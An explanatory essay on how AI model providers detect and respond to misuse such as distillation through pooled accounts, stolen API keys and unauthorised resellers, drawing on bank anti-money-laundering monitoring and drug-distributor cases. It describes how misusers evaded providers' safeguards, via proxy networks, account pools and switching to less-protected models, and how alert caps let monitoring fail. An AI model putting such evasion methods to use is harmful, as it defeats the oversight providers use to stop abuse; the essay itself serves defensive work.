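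The text of requests can also help link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is producing training data.

To combine the signals, a provider can treat each account as a point and draw a line between any two that share a feature. Accounts in a well-connected group may have a single owner. Rarer shared features should give a line more weight, so a shared payment card should count heavily and a shared university network hardly at all.

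A provider that compares every account with every other will find many matches that are coincidences, even on rare features. 100,000 accounts make about 5 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some feature, the provider will find about 5,000 false matches. Requiring a match on a second, equally rare feature would remove nearly all of them if the two features were independent. They often aren't, because people who work in the same office share a network, keep the same hours and may use the same company card.

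Software that follows every link can also use a long chain to group accounts that have nothing in common. If account A shares a card with B, B shares a network with C, and C uses the same prompt template as D, the software will put A and D in the same group. A provider can reduce this problem by adding an account to a group only if it has strong links to several members.

Once the provider has linked accounts into a group, it can use the methods that work on a single account. It can add up the group's flags, summarise all its conversations and search them for pieces of one task. That search covers far fewer harmless conversations than a search of all the provider's customers.

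### Linking the wrong customers

Thousands of students may reach a provider through one university IP address, and mobile networks also put many subscribers behind a single address. Blocking such an address would cut off everyone using it. Attackers can make this problem worse with residential proxies, services that send traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, warned in July 2026 that these connections are risky to block because they usually have little or no history of abuse.

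Similar prompts and timing can have innocent explanations too. Developers who install the same free coding tool may all send the same long block of instructions with each request, and many businesses run automated jobs at midnight.

The hardest case is an honest group of accounts with many shared features. For example, a small IT consultancy might set up the same customer-service assistant for thirty dental practices, pay for all thirty accounts with one card, run them from one server with one prompt template, and start their nightly reports at the same time. These accounts would look more closely connected than many criminal networks, and the software would correctly link them to one controlling company.

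Common control therefore justifies adding up the flags, but not punishing anyone. The provider should also check how the flags are distributed. In the ten-account example, every account has 6 flags, which suggests they are all doing the same work. If nearly all the flags came from one dental practice, the provider should ask the consultancy about that practice alone, as it would with a single subscriber. It should also let the consultancy register the thirty accounts as related, so that the software doesn't detect the connection again every month.

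Collecting more data on users' locations can help a provider link accounts, but customers may object. Hale (2026) reported in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* that Anthropic's coding tool had been tracking whether people used it from China. According to Okta, Anthropic had developed this fingerprinting to follow proxy services for the Chinese market and planned to remove it. A provider that wants to keep its honest customers' trust should tell them what it collects for this purpose, even if it keeps the exact rules secret.

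### Stolen keys

An API key works for whoever holds it, so a thief's requests arrive under a real customer's name. In the ShinyHunters case, the attackers got companies' AI keys by breaking into those companies' software suppliers. According to Anthropic, one operator also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

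If a proxy service uses stolen keys alongside accounts it opened itself, a provider that bans every linked account will also cut off the companies whose keys were stolen. A stolen account usually shows a sudden change in network, hours and subject, while the owner's normal requests often continue. The provider should cancel the stolen key, warn the owner and leave the account open.

The same software may also appear on the API keys of several customers who are otherwise unconnected. This is one of the best signs of theft, because the thief is the only link between the customers. The provider also learns from it which other keys to check.

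Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones. The customer's program presents an ID and a secret and receives a token that soon expires. An old token found in a file is then useless, but anyone who steals the secret can request new tokens, so the customer still has to guard one long-lived credential. Accepting requests only from the customer's own network addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, would stop many thieves from using stolen credentials. This is inconvenient for a company whose software runs on its users' phones, although such a company shouldn't be putting keys in its app anyway.

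### Acting against the organisation

Banning accounts one at a time works badly against an opponent who has thousands. Anthropic says that Alibaba's first pool held nearly 5,000 accounts, and that when it banned them the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The pool belonged to a proxy network with several clients, so treating all its traffic as Alibaba's would have been a mistake.

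Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them individually. This lets the provider keep a record of how that organisation works, including its payment methods, networks and prompt templates, and compare new accounts with that record. Reviewers can then look at a new account that matches strongly before it collects 60 flags. Anthropic can also demand identity verification when it suspects unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

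Tracing takes time, and at Alibaba's peak each day of delay would have let through nearly 3 million more exchanges. But the provider can block a group of accounts once it has good evidence that they are working together to copy the model, and work out afterwards who was paying. A public accusation requires much better evidence than a block, because a mistaken accusation may be harder to undo.

Even a successful ban can move the problem elsewhere. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, where Zhipu's staff expected weaker protections.

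Some copying leaves the provider with no account to ban. SenseTime allegedly bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from apps and routing services that people used to access Claude. Those users may have been honest, and SenseTime didn't need to send Claude any requests itself. The provider therefore has to make transcripts less useful for training rival models. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, although this also withholds the full text from honest developers.

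### The customers behind a reseller

Banks have a similar difficulty with correspondent accounts. A small foreign bank without a US branch may open an account at an American bank and use it to make dollar payments for its own customers. The American bank sees one customer, but that customer may be paying on behalf of thousands of people, and may also be passing along payments from another foreign bank. Under US rules, the American bank must assess the foreign bank's business and its controls against money laundering, monitor the account, and refuse any bank that has no physical presence anywhere. It does not generally have to check the foreign bank's customers.

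Unauthorised resellers would fail even a brief assessment of this kind. Okta examined one service, with 881 registered users, that sold access to Claude for 5 to 15% of the official price. The service said it did this by pooling accounts that came with free credit on Amazon's cloud platform and routing each customer's requests through one of them. Another service advertised that it relied on free credits for startups, which at some companies run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

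Those 881 users may have wanted only a discount, and they took a risk themselves, because a proxy service can read everything that passes through it and sell the record. MiniMax allegedly set up such a service through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of its own. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to harvest the conversations. Proxies can also hide one client's requests among those of others. Anthropic found a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that finds such a network can close it for unauthorised resale, but it should not record every user as someone who tried to copy the model.

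Free credits pay for much of this trade, so a provider or cloud platform could start by withholding large credits until it has verified the company. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for startups, educational accounts and security research programmes, the routes that fraudsters used most. Okta suggests requiring a passkey at sign-up and says it has not yet seen a passkey used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This is weak evidence of how well the requirement would work, because Okta sells passkey software and fraudsters have little reason to deal with passkeys while so many services don't ask for them.

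Lawful resellers are different because a provider can write duties into their contracts. A reasonable contract would require the reseller to:

- check its customers as carefully as the provider would, and more carefully for riskier capabilities;
- attach a stable random identifier to each customer's requests;
- keep records for a fixed time, and answer the provider's questions about a flagged customer within a few days;
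- stop serving a customer whom the provider has banned, and report those it has cut off for misuse;
- refuse to supply other resellers without the provider's agreement.

Resellers may fear that the provider will use this information to take their customers. Random identifiers address most of that fear, much as blinded totals do for drug distributors, because the reseller has to reveal a customer's name only when the provider has a serious reason to ask. Small resellers will find the record-keeping expensive, so it makes sense to demand less from those that sell only ordinary models in small amounts.

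The provider also has to check whether the reseller does what it promised. It could sign up as an invented customer, as Findley and colleagues did with sellers of shell companies, and see what the reseller asks. It could also compare how much misuse resellers report, since one that reports none among 50,000 customers is probably not looking for it.

Developers have the most trouble imposing requirements on large cloud platforms. The networks that Anthropic found had spread their accounts across its own API and outside cloud platforms. A cloud platform can already match its customers' payment and network details, and it could tell the model's developer which accounts belong together without handing over their conversations. But a developer that depends on the platform for sales, and often for computing power, may not be able to insist that it do so.

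## Reviewing alerts and the cost of false positives

Watching accounts and linking them produces alerts, and a provider has to decide how many it can afford to check. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, depends on three numbers:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of misusers that the detector flags, and f is the share of honest customers that it flags. The top of the fraction represents true alerts, and the bottom represents all alerts, true and false.

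Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to misusers, and its detector flags 90% of the misusers' accounts and 1% of the rest. The detector produces 180 true alerts and 9,998 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is only 1.8%.

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends half an hour on each alert, reviewing all the alerts costs about $305,000, or $1,700 for each misuser found. Half an hour is realistic for banks. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a software vendor's page, cites a benchmark of 30 to 45 minutes for a first review. At the 45 seconds that one AmerisourceBergen employee often took, reviewing them all would cost about $7,600, but the reviewer would learn very little about each customer.

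That is the cost of checking every account once. Weekly checks would cost nearly $16 million a year. If the detector wrongly flagged honest customers at random each week, about 41% of them would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, it would mostly flag the same unusual customers repeatedly.

Catching more misusers hardly improves precision. Even if a detector flagged all 200, only 2% of the customers it flagged would be misusers. Cutting the share of honest customers flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 15%.

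The provider can also raise the base rate by checking only a riskier group of accounts. Suppose all 200 misusers are among 10,000 accounts that use some risky capability. If the provider runs the same detector only on those accounts, it gets 180 true alerts and 98 false ones, a precision of 65%. INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025) similarly recommends that banks group similar customers and estimate the risk in each group.

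### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check examines every alert and keeps 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 162 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so precision rises to about 24%. If software does the second check at almost no cost, people read 662 alerts instead of 10,178, and their time costs about $20,000, or $123 for each misuser found. However, the provider misses 18 misusers whom the first check had caught.

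The calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But 4,000 of the false alerts might come from security researchers, whose requests look like an attacker's. If the second check also relies on customers' requests, it may keep 90% of those 4,000 alerts, the same share it keeps of the true ones. It would then pass on about 3,900 false alerts in total, and precision would fall from 24% to 4%.

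Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably misjudge the same customers, so a second check is most useful if it relies on different evidence. Checking alerts against a list of security firms that the provider has already vetted would resolve many of the 4,000 at once, and asking the customers might too.

### Letting a model read the alerts

A language model can review an alert for far less than $30. At ten cents per alert, reviewing all 10,178 costs about $1,000, or less than $6 for each true alert. The detector's precision is still 1.8%, but the provider can afford to review many more alerts. It could lower the threshold until the detector flags 98% of misusers and 5% of honest customers. Reviewing the resulting 196 true alerts and 49,990 false ones would cost about $5,000.

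Money would no longer be the main limit. The software would examine more closely what 50,000 honest customers wrote, and its mistakes would matter more. If it confirmed 5% of the false alerts, about 2,500 honest customers would be wrongly accused, compared with 500 at the original threshold. A person should review the alerts the software confirms before the provider acts, since closing an honest company's account can take down its product.

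Human reviewers may clear alerts without reading them, and when 98% of alerts are false, a reviewer who clears every one is right 98% of the time. A provider can test for this by mixing known cases of misuse into the queue and counting how many the reviewers clear, and it can test a model the same way.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Bankers and software vendors often claim that 90% to 95% of transaction monitoring alerts are false positives. NICE Actimize's *Silencing the Noise*, a vendor's brochure, says "up to 95%", citing unnamed studies. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on Columbia University's website, gives 90% to 95% as an average. Furst's guest post on another vendor's blog, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes the same range to the consultancy PwC.

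Redhead's *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (2021) is a better source. He compared several industry estimates and interviewed 63 people in banking, regulation, law enforcement and related fields. The estimates come from consultancies and include one in a 2010 PwC paper, which may be the source of the claim. Redhead concludes that between about 70% and 95% of alerts are false positives. Most of the people he asked put the share at 80% to 90% and thought it had hardly changed in decades.

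Consultancies and vendors earn money by helping banks reduce false alerts, so they have a reason to quote high figures. Redhead, who once worked on financial crime at HSBC, also found the data hard to collect. People with different interests agree that most alerts are false, so that claim is well supported. The evidence for the exact figure of 95% is much weaker, too weak to treat it as a measured average for all banks.

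The term "false-positive rate" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Banks use it for the share of alerts that investigators decide are neither unusual nor suspicious, while statisticians use it for the share of innocent people whom a test flags, which is f in the formula above. A bank with a 95% rate in the first sense has a precision of about 5%, but it does not flag 95% of its innocent customers. In the example of the million accounts, the rate is 98% in the banks' sense and 1% in the statisticians'.

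An investigator's decision that an alert was a false positive is only an opinion. Banks find out whether their fraud alerts were right because customers whose cards have been stolen will call them. They get no such calls about money laundering. As one specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card". Model providers face both kinds of case. The owner of a stolen API key may notice the bill and complain, but a customer who writes malware won't, and the victims probably don't know which model he used.

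### What happens to banks' alerts

*Getting to Effectiveness* reports a 2018 survey of 19 large American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, their lobby group. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, about one for every 25 alerts. They employed over 14,000 people on this and related work and spent about $2.4 billion. That is about $150 per alert, but the money also paid for customer checks and 5.2 million reports of large cash transactions.

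Some banks in the survey also recorded whether law enforcement followed up with them about a report. At the median bank, this happened for 4% of SARs. If both figures held everywhere, about one alert in 600 would lead to a follow-up. This estimate is rough because only some banks kept these records and some SARs begin with a tip from staff rather than an alert.

The share of alerts that become reports varies widely by type of banking. Redhead quotes figures from the consultancy EY of 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. EY (2018) found no improvement since 2014. Napier AI, another vendor, cites a GAO example of a large community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports.

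Alerts from bank employees are much more likely to become reports than alerts from the software. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of the alerts raised by front-office staff become reports, because the employee has already considered whether there is an ordinary explanation. But employees notice only what they see, and nobody at a model provider serves customers at a counter. The nearest equivalent is a support or sales employee who finds a customer's questions odd, and that person should have an easy way to tell the reviewers.

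Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the reports outside the 4% that drew inquiries were not necessarily ignored. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020) says that, by FinCEN's count, law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs by December 2019. The FBI told GAO that its computers search every SAR. The IRS reported that 11.7% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 financial year began directly with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. This can't be compared with the 4% because it is a share of investigations, not of reports.

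Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives FinCEN's counts for that year as 4.1 million SARs in total and 2.19 million from banks and credit unions, both up about 8%. If banks and credit unions still reviewed 25 alerts for each report they filed, they would have reviewed about 55 million alerts.

A few good reports could justify many wasted hours, so low precision alone does not make the system a failure. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, considered the American system an obvious improvement on having no rules. They found it much harder to say how well it works against a more realistic standard, but several signs suggested that it falls far short of what is possible.

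### Reporting too much

A bank that fears fines for failing to report can protect itself by reporting more. Baer (2017), speaking for the banks, told Congress that this fear gave compliance officers "powerful incentives" to file as many suspicious activity reports (SARs) as possible. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, used a mathematical model to show how excessive reporting can make the reports useless.

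The model has one payment, one bank and a government. The bank can pay to monitor the payment, which gives it a signal of whether the payment is laundering. The signal is right more often than not. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering in a payment that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank's only cost for reporting an innocent customer is the paperwork.

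Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of payments are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A payment that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and an ordinary-looking one has a 0.11% chance. Monitoring costs $20 a payment, a report costs $50, and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. In the full model the government chooses this last figure, but fixing it here makes the bank's decision easier to follow. The table gives the bank's average cost per payment.

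| Fine | Don't monitor | Monitor and report suspicious payments | Monitor and report everything | Cheapest for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10 | $26 | $70 | Don't monitor |
| $100,000 | $100 | $35 | $70 | Report suspicious payments |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $125 | $70 | Report everything |

With the lowest fine, the bank saves money by not checking payments. With the middle fine, it does what the government wants. With the highest fine, even an ordinary-looking payment carries an expected fine of $112 (0.11% × 10% × $1,000,000), which is more than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank reports every payment. The reports then don't help the government identify laundering, because the chance that a reported payment is laundering falls from 8.3% to 1%, the same as for any payment.

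In Takáts's full model, raising the fine at first increases the number of prosecutions, but too high a fine brings the number back down to where it started. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank still pays for monitoring and reports that help nobody.

Takáts suggests lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. He also finds that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught.

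He offers some American evidence. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines were rising. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. This fits the model, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after September 2001.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Regulatory pressure can therefore increase the number of useful reports, at least when inspectors examine how a bank works and don't rely only on the threat of a fine.

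The model also depends on the assumption that a bank cannot explain how suspicious it is. Real SARs contain a written account, and a computer can search millions of them and rank the most worrying first. Weak reports do less damage when readers can get to the strong ones first. A provider should therefore attach a score and the main evidence to every alert or report it passes on, so that the reader can start with the most serious.

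The same problem can arise inside a company. If a provider criticises its reviewers whenever they clear a misuser but never when they escalate an honest customer, they will escalate nearly everything. Senior staff then have to review almost every alert. The provider can remove much of this incentive by measuring both kinds of mistake, with a second reviewer rechecking a sample of cleared and escalated cases.

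### U.S. Bank and the alerts nobody saw

U.S. Bank, by contrast, limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle, and prosecutors charged its parent company in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the company accepted as accurate, describes how the limits worked.

The bank bought monitoring software called SearchSpace in 2004. One part of it gave every transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts. It reviewed up to 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 and only 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank usually said that investigators' time was better spent on a second part of the software, a set of 22 rules that found more suspicious activity. But it also capped the alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

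Reviewing a fixed number of alerts moves the threshold in the wrong direction when criminals become more active. More transactions get high scores, so a transaction has to look worse than before to make the top 500. A fixed score threshold would produce more alerts in a bad month, and managers would at least see that they were short of staff.

According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank also blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after its last one, no matter how suspicious the new activity was. When the bank examined three of its rules in 2013, it found that the 90-day limit had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A model provider that wants to avoid reviewing the same customer every week can reasonably silence exact repeats of an alert that a reviewer has cleared. If it silences the whole account for 90 days, a criminal who passes one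 review will go three months without another.

For much of this period, U.S. Bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013 its report on wire transfers listed over 57,000 customers (some perhaps more than once), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. The officer in charge of the programme had warned in a 2009 memo that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". Several months after a second memo, the bank hired two more investigators.

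A new officer arrived in 2012 and ordered the bank to end its limit of 500 alerts a month. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with a fixed score threshold, which looked properly risk-based in the settings but was chosen so that the software would still produce about 500 alerts a month.

After regulators intervened, the bank reviewed six months of transactions again, this time without these limits. The review produced 24,179 more alerts, and the bank filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million. The review also covered Western Union transfers by people who were not its customers, which the bank had not monitored. About 9% of the new alerts led to a report. That is near the top of the 2% to 10% range that Redhead found typical, so the alerts U.S. Bank had been suppressing were about as likely to lead to a report as those other banks reviewed.

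U.S. Bancorp and its subsidiary bank agreed to pay $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The bank also spent over $200 million on improvements, and by 2018 it had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

### Testing below the threshold

U.S. Bank knew what it was missing because it did below-threshold testing, in which investigators review a sample of cases that fell just short of an alert as if they had set one off. The threshold is too high if many of these cases deserve a report, and probably low enough if investigators find hardly anything.

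By October 2009, the bank had tested 47 cases that fell less than 10% outside its thresholds, and 17 of them (36%) led to a SAR, though the memo reporting the result gave the share as 26%. Even this small sample showed a serious problem. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests told his superior that the share of such cases that led to a SAR had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year for the four rules tested.

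Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of these customers would eventually cross the threshold and get a review then. The employee who came up with this reason had looked at a small sample in which fewer than half crossed it.

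The test does not protect a company that is unwilling to learn the result. A model provider could make the test harder to abandon by deciding in advance what result will lower the threshold, and by sending the results to someone who does not pay for the reviewers. An outside check of the software would also help. U.S. Bank's regulator recommended one, but the employee who managed SearchSpace kept writing the assessments himself, noting that an outside auditor would cost "tens of thousands".

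The test is harder for a model provider than for the bank because misuse may be much rarer. In the million-account example, 989,822 accounts set off no alert, and 20 of them belong to misusers. A random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include none of those 20. The provider should therefore sample from the accounts with the highest scores below the threshold, where missed misusers are most likely to be.

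Reviewers can miss misuse when they check only a sample of accounts. If they check 500 of the next 10,000 accounts and find no misuse, the true share could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 misusers among the 10,000. (Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the highest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence.) AI review is useful here because it is cheap. At ten cents an account, a model could read all 10,000 for $1,000, and people could check the ones it flagged.

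A provider also learns little from the samples near the threshold about misusers who score very low, such as the dating-app studio whose exchanges each looked ordinary on their own. It has to find them through other sources, such as victims' complaints or reports by other companies, and then work out why its detector scored them low.

### Machine learning in bank monitoring

Banks increasingly use machine learning to predict from past cases which alerts are worth a person's time. Most published results come from the companies that sell the software. *Bank Reduces False Positives 31 Percent*, a case study by the vendor NICE Actimize, describes a bank that used such software to send risky alerts straight to the right investigators and "hibernate" those that were probably false. Sanction Scanner advertises reductions in false positives of 70% to 80%.

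These reductions improve precision less than their size suggests. At a bank where 95 of every 100 alerts are false, removing 31% of the false ones leaves about 66, along with the five true alerts, so 93% are still false. Removing 80% leaves 19, and 79% are still false. Both reductions save staff time, but most of the remaining work would be clearing innocent customers.

A vendor's figure for false positives is also incomplete without the number of true alerts that the software set aside. A bank that ignored 31% of its alerts at random would remove about 31% of its false positives, but it would also miss about 31% of the true ones. AmerisourceBergen's redesign greatly reduced the number of flagged orders, but that reduction alone doesn't show that detection improved.

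Redhead, whose sources are not limited to vendors, called the early evidence on these reforms limited and anecdotal but broadly positive. He expected only gradual improvement because each bank still sees just its own part of a criminal's transactions.

The software also learns from past investigators' decisions, including their mistakes. If U.S. Bank had trained a model on its own reviews, the training data would have included almost no examples from the thousands of customers below the caps, and the model might have learned to classify them as safe. The below-threshold samples would have been some of the most useful training data.

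Machine-learning scores can also be hard for investigators to interpret because each score may combine dozens of weak signals. INFORMS points out that the usual tools for explaining a score list which inputs mattered most, and that investigators without technical training struggle to turn such a list into a reason for suspicion. This is easier for a model provider because its evidence is text. The software can show a reviewer the three or four requests that triggered the alert.

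Before relying on new software to dismiss alerts, a provider could run it alongside the old system for a month without acting on its decisions. Reviewers would work through all the alerts without knowing which ones the software would have dismissed. This requires a month of full review, but it shows how many hours the software would save and how many misusers it would miss. Afterwards, the provider should keep reviewing a small random sample of dismissed alerts, because attackers will change their behaviour and the software may not detect the change.

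## Holding, restricting or closing an account

Reviewers are seldom certain that a customer is misusing the model, even when an alert still worries them after they have read it. How certain the provider needs to be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In an invented example, closing an honest company's account costs it $200,000, while closing a misuser's account prevents $50,000 of harm. Closing the account is then worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is above 80%, because 200,000 ÷ (200,000 + 50,000) = 0.8. A one-day hold that costs an honest company $2,000 and prevents $10,000 of harm by a misuser is worthwhile if the chance is above about 17%.

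The provider can act on weak evidence if the action is minor and easy to undo. It can also refuse a single request on weak evidence if the possible harm is enormous, as when a customer asks for help making a pathogen more dangerous.

| Response | Evidence it should need | How easily the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | An unusual pattern that may have an innocent cause | Nothing to undo, but a criminal learns that someone has noticed |
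| Slow or hold requests | One high-risk request, or a sudden rise in flags | Within minutes or hours, though the customer may miss a deadline |
| Withdraw one capability | Repeated flags in the same risky area | Easily, and the rest of the service keeps working |
| Demand verification | Doubt about who controls the account | Easily, if the customer has the right documents |
| Close the account | Strong evidence of more than one kind, which a person has reviewed | Slowly, and the customer's own product may have been down for days |

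### Smaller steps than a ban

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes several of these steps for API customers using GPT-5 and later models. The mildest is a delay. A model's reply normally appears a few words at a time, but OpenAI may hold back the whole reply to a user it finds suspicious while it runs more checks. The user then receives the reply only if it passes, so an honest user whose reply passes loses just a little time.

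An organisation that repeatedly reaches OpenAI's high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to GPT-5. A week should give an honest company enough time to find the subscriber causing the trouble, but a dishonest company could use that time to finish what it was doing, so the provider has to keep blocking the dangerous replies in the meantime.

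OpenAI can also block a single end user if the API customer labels its requests with end-user identifiers. But it says it cannot currently unblock an identifier. A company could give a wrongly blocked subscriber a new identifier, but a company protecting an abuser would do the same. A provider should be able to reverse its own blocks, especially if it applies them automatically.

OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its cybersecurity models. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, a company may lose access for everybody unless it uses user identifiers, in which case OpenAI may block only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI admits that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

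A provider can withdraw a capability and still leave the customer with a working product. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described how OpenAI did this in its coding tool, Codex. When the software flagged a request as a possible cyberattack, it sent the request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at such work. After repeated flags, it could send all of the account's requests there until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction ended. Codex displayed a notice of the switch. Without one, a developer might unknowingly rely on a weaker model's security review.

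### The orders that Masters held

Asking the customer is the easiest response, but it only helps if someone checks the answer. The drug wholesaler Masters Pharmaceutical lost its DEA registration largely because its staff didn't check the answers customers gave.

In 2009, Masters settled allegations that it had filled suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. It paid $500,000 and promised to build a system to detect such orders. The system combined the computer program, which held orders that exceeded a pharmacy's six-month high or broke its usual pattern, with a written procedure for employees.

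When the program held an order, an employee had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, write it down and verify it independently. The employee also had to get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month and read its whole file, including notes from any visits. Visitors looked for signs such as long queues at odd hours or a car park full of out-of-state number plates. If everything was consistent with a legitimate business, Masters could ship the order. Otherwise it had to refuse the order and report it to the DEA.

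According to Pillard's opinion for the appeals court, the staff skipped some or all of this procedure hundreds of times. They deleted some held orders and shipped others after reducing them enough to avoid the hold. They released many orders with no record that anyone had called the pharmacy. They approved some on the grounds that the orders were within the pharmacy's limit, although the program had held them for exceeding it.

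When Masters employees did call a pharmacy, they tended to believe what they heard. A pharmacy called City View said that it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical centre, but Masters had no record of the homes' names or how many people lived there. Another, Medical Plaza, said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether those doctors' specialties involved prescribing strong opioids. Masters also charged Medical Plaza $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, which should have led employees to ask how the pharmacy was making money. Employees sometimes noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but did not tell the DEA about their doubts.

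Masters' chief compliance officer testified that staff had investigated every held order. The DEA did not believe this, partly because the files contained so little. Masters had said it kept permanent records of its decisions, so the DEA treated a missing record of a call as evidence that no one had made the call.

### Why a held order was suspicious

The court had two reasons for rejecting Masters' argument that its program picked out only potentially suspicious orders.

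The first was the wording of the regulation, which uses the term "unusual". The program held orders because they departed from a six-month trend, which makes them unusual in the ordinary sense of the word. Masters could not change this by calling its alerts preliminary, because the legal definition still applied.

The second was that Masters' argument would have made its position worse. If the program did not identify suspicious orders, then only the employees' investigations could, and since the employees routinely failed to investigate, Masters would have had no working system.

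A distributor that reports a held order and refuses to ship it does not have to investigate. To ship the order without reporting it, the distributor has to resolve every sign of trouble that made the order suspicious.

Reducing an order kept some tablets off the illegal market, but it also hid the pharmacy's attempt to buy more, and the court regarded such attempts as powerful evidence of illegal business. A model provider makes the same mistake if it blocks a dangerous request without recording which account sent it, because it loses the evidence that the customer keeps trying.

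Masters also complained that the DEA had inspected the new system in August 2009 and raised no written objection. The policies were days old at the time, and an investigator had said only that they could work if staff implemented them properly. The court saw no reason to treat this as approval of what the staff did later.

The judges asked only whether the DEA's reading of its own regulation was reasonable and whether the agency had enough evidence, and both tests favour the agency. They did not find that most held orders were going to the black market.

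### A reason to flag less

The ruling makes each alert a liability until someone deals with it. A distributor's program might hold 1,000 orders a month when its staff can properly investigate only 200. The distributor must then either refuse and report the other 800, most of which may be for real patients, or break the law with each one it ships. If it loosens the program to hold only 200 orders, the backlog disappears and the company's records look better, but any illegal orders among the other 800 ship unreported.

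*Making the Right Call*, by the economic consultancy Analysis Group, warns of the opposite reaction. It suggests that a distributor with too many alerts may stop relying on human review and over-report, which could block medicine that patients need without helping the authorities. Both reactions are possible, but distributors have a financial incentive to flag less, because a distributor that reports an order without investigating also loses the sale. Excessive reporting costs a bank little, since it can report a customer and keep the business.

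The law limits this, because a regulator can challenge a weak design, as the government did with AmerisourceBergen's. But counting 800 alerts that nobody opened is much easier than proving that a threshold should have been lower.

A model provider can create the same incentive internally if it judges its safety team by the number of unresolved alerts. It would do better to let reviewers close weak alerts quickly and record the reason.

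### Honest customers who lose service

Drug thresholds have also affected people who did nothing wrong. In its 2015 survey, GAO estimated that over half of distributors had placed stricter limits on what their customers could order. Of these, 84% said DEA enforcement had influenced them to a great or moderate extent. Among the pharmacies that answered, 52 of 84 individual pharmacies and 18 of 29 chain head offices said the stricter limits had restricted, to a great or moderate extent, their ability to supply patients with legitimate needs.

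Pharmacies earn money from these sales, so they have a reason to complain about limits. The survey also did not count patients who went without medicine. DEA officials told GAO that they generally did not believe enforcement had reduced access. But FDA Law Blog's *GAO Reports on DEA's Interactions with its Registrants* also noted that no available data linked the DEA's enforcement actions to a fall in diversion.

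The patient in this chain is not the distributor's customer and cannot appeal to it. End users are in the same position when a model provider cuts off the company whose product they use. If the hospital in the opening example lost access, its doctors would lose their summaries because of something another department had done.

US law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. If the bank also closes the account, an honest customer can't correct the mistake because nobody will explain it. Such mistakes could be common if banks closed every account they reported, because a report requires only a suspicion.

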